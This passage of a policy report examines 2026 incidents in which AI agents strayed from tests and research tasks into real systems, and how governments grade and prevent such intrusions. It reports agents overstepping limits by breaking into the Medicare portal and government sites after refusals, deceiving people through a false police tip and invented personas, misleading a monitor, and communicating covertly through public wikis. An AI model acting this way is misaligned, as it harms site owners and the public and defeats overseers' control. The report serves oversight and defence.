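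Sources disagree about how many packages were involved. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* gives more than 2,000 over two days, and RubyGems reports removing more than 500. Mend's *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack* refers to "tens of thousands" from thousands of accounts. Because Mend's figure is far above the others and Mend sells the product that flagged the attack, the figure needs more support than a company blog post.

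A state would care most about services people cannot wait for, such as emergency lines or benefit payments. Agents have already sent very heavy traffic to government websites, as the Education Department found, but no disclosed case has involved the loss of an essential service.

### Hidden communication among agents

Agents can communicate through any place where one can write and another can read, even if nobody designed it for that purpose. An operator who monitors each agent separately may miss these messages. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents communicated through a package store. Other agents took over DSEwiki, a little-known German wiki, and turned it into a message board, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Anyone could have read the messages, but few people were looking at the site.

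Agents that share discoveries this way resemble spies using a dead drop, a place where they leave material for one another without meeting. Investigators who find one agent may see only part of the operation, and stopping that agent leaves its discoveries available to the rest. Anthropic found no attempt at coordination in any of its four incidents, all of which involved agents working alone. But deliberate attackers could copy the method, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* warns that they may adopt "autonomous offensive agent collectives".

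### Persistence

An intruder who wants to return leaves a way back in, such as a new account, a permission for an outside application or a change to a program. In an opinion piece on the victims of AI agents, TechRadar advises companies to search for these, and for notes left for other agents, after an incident. Stopping the agent does not cancel the keys it has copied. Hugging Face faced a similar problem when agents connected an outside machine to its private network.

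A more serious kind of persistence would be an agent copying its model's weights to outside machines, where it could keep working after its developer shut down the original. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Anthropic reported in July that Claude had not done this in any of the three incidents it had found, and the published accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion do not describe it either. The threat remains hypothetical, but security agencies take it seriously because a state could no longer end such an intrusion by asking the developer to shut down the model.

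A model can also run without proper supervision while it is still on its developer's computers. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's risk report for August 2026 covers "an instance of unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources". This appears to be a lapse in oversight rather than an escape.

### Deception of people

On the night of July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, falsely claiming, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which was the police department's page for unsolved murders. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and entering personal data, but not submitting forms, according to The Pulse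 of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

The website's filter marked the tip as spam, and investigators never received it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that police found no unauthorised access to their systems. The form was open to the public, so the episode was not unintended access. The harm was to the integrity of the information police rely on. A more detailed tip might have sent detectives after an innocent person, and a large number could make a tip line useless. The same applies to other government forms. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that Anthropic's agents also sent the State Department 20 visa applications, all incomplete.

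Agents may also mislead the automated monitors meant to catch them. When Anthropic ran a new monitor on the records of the PyPI attack, the monitor missed the attack because it accepted Mythos 5's repeated claims to be in a simulation. So far this has happened only in a test after the attack, but it is worrying because developers increasingly rely on AI systems to read records that are too long for people to review.

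### Physical damage

No disclosed incident involved an uninstructed agent damaging a power grid, a water system or a hospital. An agent could cause such harm directly by reaching the computers that control pumps, switches or medical equipment and changing how they work, or less directly by disabling ordinary computers that staff need, such as those holding patients' records. Opus 4.7's deletion of a company's records shows that agents can act destructively during a test, but it is weak evidence that they could cause a blackout.

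Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* lists utilities and hospitals among the organisations that could face greater risk as more capable models spread. Many of them are poorly equipped to respond. Harry Thomas of the security firm Frenos pointed out that whoever receives a 2 a.m. alert at a small water utility may have to work out what can be disconnected without cutting off the water. At such a utility, even an intruder that changes nothing could disrupt service, because staff might have to shut systems down to be safe.

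### Deliberate attacks with the same tools

People also deliberately use AI agents to attack systems. On November 30, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an alert on agentic offensive frameworks, tools in which AI agents automate stages of an attack. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) names five, including ARTEX, which the FBI has also warned about separately. By November, CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. It gives no figures and does not report physical damage.

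CISA states that the frameworks let attackers work faster, against more organisations and by more routes, but do not change the attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they exploit. It therefore recommends familiar measures: putting fewer systems on the internet, fixing flaws promptly, limiting what each account can do and dividing networks so that an intruder cannot cross them easily. Many of these measures would also have hindered the accidental intrusions, in which Claude got into its victims' systems through weaknesses such as poor passwords and pages that required no login.

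Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* reports that an intrusion can now go from first entry to data theft in minutes, and that both state-sponsored groups and extortion gangs use AI attack frameworks. Florian Roth of the security firm Nextron Systems argues in the same article that scale matters as much as speed. Skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, so a small organisation with unusual software was fairly safe. An AI agent can examine that organisation's forgotten web pages and old code as closely as a person would examine a bank's. However, the tools generate a lot of detectable activity, and CISA recommends watching for sudden bursts of it.

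The FBI followed on December 1 with Countershift, a six-step approach to keeping essential services running during attacks. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that several practitioners welcomed the advice but doubted that guidance alone would help small operators with nobody on duty at night.

Anthropic (2026) reported that over six months it disrupted operations in which suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and political activists used Claude. A network that can withstand these attackers is also better protected against an AI agent that reaches outside its test environment.

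### When no human chose the target

Deterrence works by persuading someone that an attack would do them more harm than good. Governments threaten hackers with prison and hostile states with sanctions or retaliation. None of these threats could have protected the security company that installed the PyPI package, because nobody had decided to attack it. A government can still punish a developer for careless testing, but this is more like regulating a dangerous industry than deterring an enemy.

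Warning the agent itself may have some effect. When Anthropic re-ran parts of Opus 4.7's attack with added clues that nobody had authorised it, the model went ahead significantly less often. But Mythos 5 stopped only when the researchers gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

An agent's choice of victim is also hard to predict. A foreign ministry can prepare for the spies it expects, and a bank for thieves. But Opus 4.7's victim happened to share a name with an invented company, and an internal Anthropic research model found its victim after scanning roughly 9,000 targets. An organisation with no enemies and nothing worth stealing therefore cannot assume that such an agent will leave it alone. The agents' aims were easier to predict, since Anthropic's models kept to the exercise throughout. They had no plan to sell the data or use it for blackmail, which made the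 intrusions less harmful than a spy's would have been.

Human attackers usually stop once they have what they came for, or when arrest looks likely. Anthropic's agents worked for between 10 and 34 hours per run, and stopped or continued for reasons that no victim could have influenced. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real but continued, assuming the company was part of the exercise. The internal research model stopped once it worked out that the system it had entered had no connection with the test, but it usually kept attacking when Anthropic re-ran the episode from earlier points. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. If an agent has no acceptable way to give up, the intrusion may continue until its operator notices.

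### Were these ordinary security failures?

Some specialists think talk of a new kind of threat distracts from bad management. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* argues that the techniques were largely familiar and most of the agents' actions failed. On this view, OpenAI removed its models' safeguards for the test and should have compensated with stricter isolation, separate credentials and automatic shutdown. In July, Anthropic similarly described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model.

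The sceptics are right about prevention, and Anthropic still believes proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents. But Recorded Future does not regard the Hugging Face intrusion as "merely a harmless laboratory accident", because the agents chose and combined the steps themselves and acted at a speed that existing controls may not withstand.

Anthropic has since withdrawn its July explanation. It now thinks its models were biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated, and reckless in pursuing their task. In one experiment that supports this view, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the attack. An ordinary testing program on the same badly configured machine would not have reasoned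 its way to publishing malware.

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. The RubyGems and Philadelphia cases are a reason for caution about this, because OpenAI's agents were looking up public information and Haiku 4.5 was practising everyday tasks on web pages. Developers therefore cannot solve the whole problem by isolating their hacking tests.

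## AI agents in government systems

Governments publish much of the data needed to answer research questions, from health spending to historical records, so AI agents doing routine research often ended up on government websites in 2026. Some tried to break in when a website refused a request. These attempts succeeded in Australia but failed at a US government department and Canada's national archive.

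### The Medicare statistics portal

In June, OpenAI asked an experimental internal model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). The model lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an old portal where researchers look up totals for the public health scheme. Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, runs the portal.

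The agent broke in between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19 in Canberra (still June 18 in the United States). These details come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. The portal had refused some of the agent's requests. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the agent then chose to "scale the fence", as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent found that the server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, with no account or password.

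The agent read some of the portal's internal program files and settings, listed other files, and copied health statistics that were not public. It also created a small test file on the server and read it back. On September 10, OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials or personal information, deleted data, or created a lasting way back in. Anews and Mediafax's *Compania OpenAI și-a cerut scuze public* both report that OpenAI had concluded that the model did access credentials by the time it apologized on September 28 in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Services Australia therefore began its response with incorrect information about whether credentials had been accessed, one of the most important questions after a break-in.

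OpenAI still says the agent opened no individual patient records. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) describes the portal as containing private information, but Australian officials say it held only aggregate statistics and was separate from the systems that process people's claims. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "minor" in terms of personal privacy.

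#### Twelve weeks before the government knew

OpenAI discovered the break-in while reviewing billions of past training and test runs after the Hugging Face intrusion. Its security team had recorded the case internally by August 12, but the company did not write to Services Australia until September 10, 84 days after the break-in. OpenAI attributed the delay after discovery to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Marles met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in early September and said Altman did not mention the break-in, according to a Guardian report cited in *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) by the incident-tracking site Bot Mutiny.

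OpenAI sent its notice to an inbox for public reports of security flaws. Staff checked the inbox once a day and opened the email about 35 hours after it arrived. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI's AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*, OpenAI described the matter as "a security vulnerability identified during our review of OpenAI model activity". The agency's security team accordingly spent the next working days checking whether the vulnerability was real. It confirmed the flaw on September 15 and informed the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, the same day.

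The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email. Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until September 22, although OpenAI had offered a briefing in its first message.

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, including about four weeks after it knew what had happened. But the government then took twelve days to ask its first questions. The email's wording probably contributed, since a report of a flaw is less urgent than a report that somebody has already used it. Australia's national auditor had also found Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024).

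#### The taskforce and the Sydney hearing

Albanese disclosed the break-in on September 24, Australian time, while he was in New York for the UN General Assembly. He announced a forensic investigation with the ASD's help and a taskforce to review how the government handles cyber incidents involving AI. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, asked for the portal's data to be moved to the government's newer and better protected site for public data.

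Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on October 6. He said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and that an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in an unexpected way. He said this had allowed the company to warn New South Wales about another case of improper access within 48 hours. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same hearing that his company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. Both accounts appear in Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). The two companies also said they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

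The prime minister's department carried out the review with the ASD, Services Australia and other bodies. On November 10, the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but it withheld the findings, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes. The public therefore still relies largely on OpenAI for information about what the agent did inside the portal, and OpenAI has already had to correct its first account.

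#### Other Australian sites

OpenAI's review also found activity at three other Australian bodies: the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, Victoria's health department and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Marles said in September that these contacts appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information.

This reassurance was premature, because agents had found an exposed access key for a Victorian health reporting system and used it to retrieve configuration details and aggregate survey results. OpenAI later reported a fifth affected body, the New South Wales parks service. A model researching wildfires had sent specially written queries to the agency's fire-history service and used the replies to work out how the underlying database was organised, which the service was not meant to reveal. OpenAI says its models opened no individual medical or criminal records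 at any of these sites.

### US and Canadian websites

*OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, September 25, 2026) reported the agents' contacts with three US agencies. The three cases differed, and only the Census Bureau case involved an improper method that succeeded. The table also includes a Canadian case that the AI evaluation laboratory Transluce described in its study of agents on government websites.

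| Website | Data the agents obtained | Improper attempt to get in | Result of the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | Public census data | Use of credentials that someone had exposed online | Succeeded |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission | Public information | None found, according to OpenAI | None |
| US Department of Education | Replies to ordinary public queries | Database injection | Failed |
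| Library and Archives Canada | No known non-public data | Database injection | Failed |

Database injection, usually called SQL injection after the language that most databases use, exploits websites that pass a visitor's input straight to their database. The attacker enters a database command where the site expects a name or number, and the site runs the command unless it was built to treat input as ordinary text.

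The attempt on the Education Department's website came on June 17, the day before the Medicare break-in. Transluce matched the roughly 200,000 requests to a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark for research agents. When the site's defences obstructed them, the agents tried SQL injection, according to TechRadar's *AI agents aggressively tried to hack US and Canadian government websites*. The department learned of the attempt from an outside source on September 25 and later confirmed that it had no impact.

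In Canada, roughly 900 requests came on May 28 and June 9, apparently from agents looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. The injection attempts returned empty pages. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security said the attacks had failed and that it had "no indication" that government systems had been compromised.

#### Were they OpenAI's agents?

The evidence that AI agents made these requests is stronger than the evidence about whose agents they were. A match with a benchmark question suggests testing rather than espionage, but it does not show which company was responsible, because developers can test their models on one another's benchmarks. Another agent tried to register for data access at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis under the name "OpenAI Research", which suggests a link to OpenAI, but anyone could have entered that name.

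Transluce and DiMolfetta's headline both attribute the Education Department attempt to OpenAI's agents. TechRadar treats the attribution as unconfirmed for both the American and Canadian attempts, and Transluce also has doubts about the Canadian one. OpenAI told the Washington Post that it was looking into the reports and had contacted Canadian officials.

### How a search becomes an attack

No intelligence service would take such risks for divorce records more than a century old. The agents probably treated a refusal as another technical problem to solve. Websites reject requests for many innocent reasons, such as a mistyped code or a missing field, and a useful agent has to try again with a different value. An agent under test may also get no credit for reporting that it could not find the answer, whereas a person could telephone the archive or give up.

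The Education Department requests fit this explanation. In the 40 seconds before the injection attempt, the agents entered a series of unusual values in a field for state ID numbers. Trying another number is ordinary troubleshooting, and an agent searching for any input that works may try a database command as simply the next option, even though entering one is an attack. Transluce's researchers also do not infer malicious intent from the sequence.

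The same study describes how agents behaved on federal sites and on sites in several US states, including California, Texas and New York. They sent huge numbers of requests, altered web addresses, guessed file names, signed up with disposable email addresses, tried to get past systems that block automated visitors, and reused exposed credentials. An agent that evades a block acts against the site owner's stated wishes, even when the data behind the block is public.

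A clear refusal is therefore a good practical place to draw the line. Albanese made the same point about the Medicare portal, where the agent got around several blocks. However, refusals are not always clear. The New South Wales fire-history service answered the model's queries, and the model obtained private information from the answers without opening a protected file. This seems like an attack because the model wrote the queries to extract information that the service did not offer, but a count of blocked requests would miss it.

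In *AI Agents Tried to Hack US and Canadian Government Sites*, Abdullahi (2026) treats the failed attempts as a warning about automated searches of public data. A developer would have no reason to expect trouble from a question about skin medicines, and an agent usually needs the internet to answer it.

### Why officials expect more cases

Former officials and security experts were predicting accidental intrusions into US federal systems before OpenAI disclosed its agents' contacts with those systems. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*, reported on August 10 that they saw ageing systems, contractors, and agencies' own adoption of AI as likely routes. The Medicare break-in, still secret at the time, had already shown that intrusion through ageing systems was realistic.

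Old systems are a problem because their makers may no longer fix flaws and agencies tend to leave them running while spending money elsewhere. A statistics portal without personal records is easy to neglect, but it may still run on a government server. An intruder who controls that server can look for credentials that work on more sensitive systems. No published account suggests that the Medicare agent did this.

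Contractors add to the risk because they hold government data and connect to government networks, but agencies do not directly control their security. An agent could reach official information through a supplier without accessing a government website. After the Hugging Face breach, the head of FedRAMP (the US programme that approves cloud services for federal use) told suppliers to stay out of government if they are slow to fix flaws, according to a July headline in Nextgov.

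An agency's own agent poses a different danger because it starts inside the network with valid credentials. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* warns that agents can overreach or take unintended steps when their boundaries are unclear, and that the risk grows when they have broad access to government systems. For example, an agent that helps staff answer benefit enquiries might open a restricted database because the answer is there. Website defences would not stop it, and the agency would be both the agent's operator and the victim of the unauthorised access.

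The forecasts have some official support. In October, the ASD wrote in its annual threat report that "new threats have emerged from the unintended actions of AI agents and model testing". But most of the report concerned deliberate attacks, including by hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. None of these sources includes an estimate of how many accidental intrusions to expect, so the forecasts are best read as a list of weak points.

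### Would ordinary security be enough?

Many officials think agencies mainly need to follow long-standing security advice. In 2026, Australia's Department of Home Affairs advised agencies that they did not need the most advanced AI models to stay protected and referred them to the Essential Eight, the ASD's list of basic protections, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. Defence Connect's *AI is ‘rapidly transforming’ cyber security risk, Five Eyes agencies warn* reports similar advice from agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their list largely matches CISA's advice on agentic offensive frameworks, but adds dealing with old technology and rehearsing for incidents.

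The government cases mostly support this view. The injection attempts in Washington and Ottawa used one of the oldest and best understood attacks on websites, and ordinary protections seem to have stopped them. Retiring the old Medicare portal sooner would have removed the agent's way in, and cancelling exposed keys would have prevented the improper access at the Census Bureau and in Victoria.

The main difficulty is how quickly attackers exploit flaws. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said that the time between a flaw's detection and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Even if these figures are rough, an agency that reads its warnings once a day will sometimes be too late. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against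 AI enabled cyber attacks* advises boards to accept brief outages of public services so that staff can install fixes quickly. It also tells them to make a named executive accountable for the organisation's own use of AI and for attacks by others.

Services Australia learned that an agent had been inside its portal only because OpenAI searched its own records, and better security at the agency would not have revealed the intrusion. The Education Department also heard about the attempt on its site from outsiders. Agencies can close most of the routes these agents used, but they will still depend on developers to monitor research tasks and to report intrusions promptly to someone who can act on them.

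## When an intrusion becomes a national security matter

Governments already grade cyber incidents by severity, and the grade affects which officials take charge and how much help the victim gets. The people who designed these scales had human attackers in mind. The scales also apply only after an incident, so officials who want to know how likely a serious accident is have to look at tests of AI models.

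### How governments grade incidents

#### The American scale

The United States rates cyber incidents from 0 to 5 on a scale that accompanies Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), a 2016 White House order on how federal agencies work together after one. The rating reflects the incident's expected effect on public health or safety, national security, economic security, foreign relations, civil liberties and public confidence. The numbers below come from SecurityWeek and the names from CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, which also divide the bottom of the scale into two grades.

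| Level | Name and colour | Expected effect on those interests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Emergency (black) | Imminent threat to large-scale critical services, the stability of the national government or people's lives |
| 4 | Severe (red) | Significant impact likely |
| 3 | High (orange) | Demonstrable impact likely |
| 2 | Medium (yellow) | Impact possible |
| 1 | Low (green) | Impact unlikely |
| 0 | Baseline (white) | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential event |

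An incident becomes a "significant cyber incident" at level 3, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *White House Issues Directive on Cyber Attacks*. Public confidence is a criterion at level 3, but CISA's description of level 4 doesn't mention it. An incident that did little more than alarm the public could therefore count as significant, but should not be rated above level 3.

CISA chooses an incident's level by scoring eight aspects of it, one of which is what the intruder did. Federal agencies that suffer an intrusion report its effect on their services, the information affected, the difficulty of recovery and where in the network they saw the activity. CISA's analysts assess the type of actor, how far other sectors depend on the victim, and how badly the country would suffer if the victim's service stopped completely.

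*Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region* describes the calculation as a weighted average:

score = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₈r₈) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₈)

Each r is the score for one aspect and each w is the weight CISA gives it. The result falls between 0 and 100, and CISA converts it into a coloured level. An average can hide an alarming score on a single aspect. If the eight aspects had equal weight, and seven scored 10 while one scored 90, the result would be only 20. Unequal weights can correct for this, but outsiders cannot check whether they do, because US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo* uses invented settings that differ from the agency's own.

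*Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019) criticises PPD-41 for not offering a standard way to rank incidents, and warns that improvised judgements will cause confusion when agencies need to act quickly. CISA's formula partly solves this problem, at least for its own analysts. CISA (2025) still relied on PPD-41 and the "significant" test in a draft update of the national response plan, so the scheme was current at the start of 2025, but its status in late 2026 is less certain.

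#### The British and Australian scales

Since 2018, the UK has sorted cyber incidents into six categories, of which category 1 is the most serious. Only the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and law enforcement can assign a category. *Categorising UK cyber incidents* (NCSC, 2023) defines the categories by harm and, for the middle ones, also by serious risk.

| Category | Harm that qualifies | Risk or early signs that also qualify |
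|---|---|---|
| 1. National cyber emergency | Sustained disruption of essential services, or an effect on national security, with severe economic or social consequences or loss of life | None |
| 2. Highly significant | Serious impact on central government, essential services, much of the population or the economy | None |
| 3. Significant | Serious impact on a large organisation or on wider or local government | Considerable risk to central government or essential services |
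| 4. Substantial | Serious impact on a medium-sized organisation | Considerable risk to a large organisation or to wider or local government |
| 5. Moderate | Attack on a small organisation | Considerable risk to a medium-sized organisation, or early signs of activity against a large one or the government |
| 6. Localised | Attack on an individual | Early signs of activity against a small or medium-sized organisation |

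The NCSC leads the response in the top three categories, and ministers take strategic charge in an emergency. Police forces usually handle the bottom two. High grades are fairly common. In one year the NCSC rated 204 of the 429 attacks it handled as nationally significant, including 18 as highly significant, according to Briefly's *NCSC demands action amid 50% surge in major UK cyberattacks*.

The Australian Signals Directorate also uses six categories, with 1 the most severe, and considers the effect of an intrusion and the importance of the organisation affected. New Zealand's scale has six categories too, and NCSC New Zealand grades incidents by their potential impact.

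### Grading three accidental intrusions

The grades below are illustrative and unofficial. They are based on what is now known about the damage and assume each victim was in the country whose scale is used.

| Case | US level | UK category | What could raise the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2 | 4 | Tampering with models or datasets that the public downloads |
| Medicare statistics portal | 1 or 2 | 5, possibly 3 | A route from the portal to systems that hold personal records |
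| Malicious PyPI package | 1 | 5 | Installation by a government department or a power company |

The Hugging Face intrusion scores highly on some of CISA's eight aspects. CISA gives the compromise of a local administrator account as an example of a significant impact on a critical service, and the agents gained far wider control. They also took credentials for important systems, a kind of information loss that CISA ranks second only to the destruction of a critical system. But the company shut them out within days, its public service kept running, and few essential services depend on it, so Level 2 seems about right. In Britain, the same intrusion would fall into category 4, as either a serious impact on a medium-sized company or a considerable risk to a large one.

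The Medicare portal intrusion is harder to grade. The agent copied unpublished statistics and, by OpenAI's later account, accessed credentials, but there is no sign that it disrupted any service. Judged on damage alone, the intrusion is level 1. The effect on public confidence could justify level 2, since the prime minister announced the break-in and set up a taskforce. The British definitions do not clearly cover a minor intrusion into central government. Category 4 does not mention central government, so the intrusion would be category 3 if investigators saw a considerable risk to other government systems, and probably category 5 if they did not.

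Mythos 5 used the PyPI package to enter one company's database. If that company were small, the case would belong in category 5. The grade would be low mainly because PyPI removed the package quickly.

None of the three clearly reaches the American threshold for a significant incident, but a recent British case may. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* mentions an AI-powered hack that disabled, for days, some online services of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. That plausibly counts as a serious impact on central government, which is category 2.

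### What the scales miss

CISA scores eight aspects of an incident, including the type of actor. An AI agent with no hostile sponsor does not fit the usual types, such as criminals, political activists and foreign states. An analyst could enter the developer, but that would describe a careless company rather than an intruder that chose its own target and methods. Leaving the answer blank is also unsafe because the public demonstration of the formula counts an unanswered item as zero, which would make a poorly understood incident look less severe.

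*Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* notes that the schema also encourages analysts to consider the "intended consequences" of what they observe. This works fairly well for a spy or an extortionist, whose aims suggest what will come next. OpenAI's agents were trying to fool a test scorer, and knowing that would have given little idea of how much access they were about to gain. The British definitions avoid this problem by leaving out the attacker's identity and motive.

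Another gap is harm that an agent could have done but did not do. CISA scores "potential impact", but defines it as the national effect of losing the victim's service completely, so the figure for Hugging Face would be the same whether the agents had read one file or taken over every server. Other parts of the formula partly make up for this, because an intruder scores higher for getting deeper into a network or taking powerful credentials. Britain's "considerable risk" wording covers potential harm more directly. Under either system, analysts still have to guess what an agent might have done next, and they have much less experience of AI agents than of criminal gangs.

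Grading incidents one at a time can also hide a pattern. The American scheme lets analysts combine connected incidents into a campaign, which normally means a series of attacks with a common purpose. OpenAI's agents entered or probed systems in several countries between May and July for unrelated reasons, so the intrusions were not a campaign in the usual sense. But they all came from one developer's agents, and that developer could have prevented most of them. Several level 1 incidents from one developer in a single summer probably deserve more attention than any one of them would get.

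### How officials judge likelihood beforehand

Few past cases exist for estimating the chance of a serious accident, so much of the evidence comes from tests. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) produced three sets of results on how agents behave with an open internet connection, how often they attack targets outside their task, and whether they can defeat a well-defended network.

#### The 122 runs with live internet access

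AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in July that went wrong. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises, and ran seven models on them 122 times in total. It had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous security work.

Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21 per cent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (about 3 per cent). These rates are rough, because one Mythos 5 agent accounted for much of the activity, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

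In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept the code, and when somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm but says that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert. Its security staff noticed the behaviour only on July 28, three days after it began, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

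The agents did not break out of a sandbox, and Willison found their behaviour "entirely unsurprising" given the open connection and missing filters. OpenAI says the instructions named the permitted targets but did not explain how agents could use the internet. Some tasks also contained an error that led the agent to conclude there was no legitimate solution. These are good reasons not to apply the rates to ordinary products, but they do not fully explain what happened, because agents also strayed in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants wishes in ways the wisher did not want.

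#### Simulated supply-chain attacks

AISI then switched off the filters again and gave agents a similar opportunity in a simulation, where they could attack a software project without affecting anyone. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2 per cent of runs. The figure was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

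Astra often asked for permission first. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. After AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to listed, local systems, Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack. The test's main weakness is that a model may behave differently when it suspects a simulation. The real rate could be lower if the model attacks because it thinks nobody can get hurt, or higher if it behaves well because it thinks somebody is watching.

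OpenAI got the opposite result in its own test. Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI therefore describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both sets of results may be accurate, since the tests put the models in different situations. But this means officials cannot treat the percentage from either set of tests as the chance that Astra will stray in a new setting, and a developer's claim that its latest model is better behaved needs checking against tests the developer did not design.

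#### A hardened network

The third test, which AISI published on December 1, measured ability. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing.

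Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several features that made the task easier than a real attack. The network had no security staff to respond, one important Windows protection was off, and a set-up error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results are not proof "that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today". He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

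An agent can cause a serious accident only if it has the ability to break in, some tendency to go outside its task and an opportunity to reach a real system. AISI's results show that the ability has grown quickly and that the tendency exists but varies greatly with the set-up. The opportunity depends on how carefully each operator isolates its agents, which no test of a model can measure. AISI has therefore given no estimate of the yearly chance of a serious accident, and any estimate would be mostly guesswork.

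### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

Developers also set their own thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models, sets "Critical" as the highest level of cyber ability. A model at this level can, without human guidance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems or carry out a complete attack on a hardened target.

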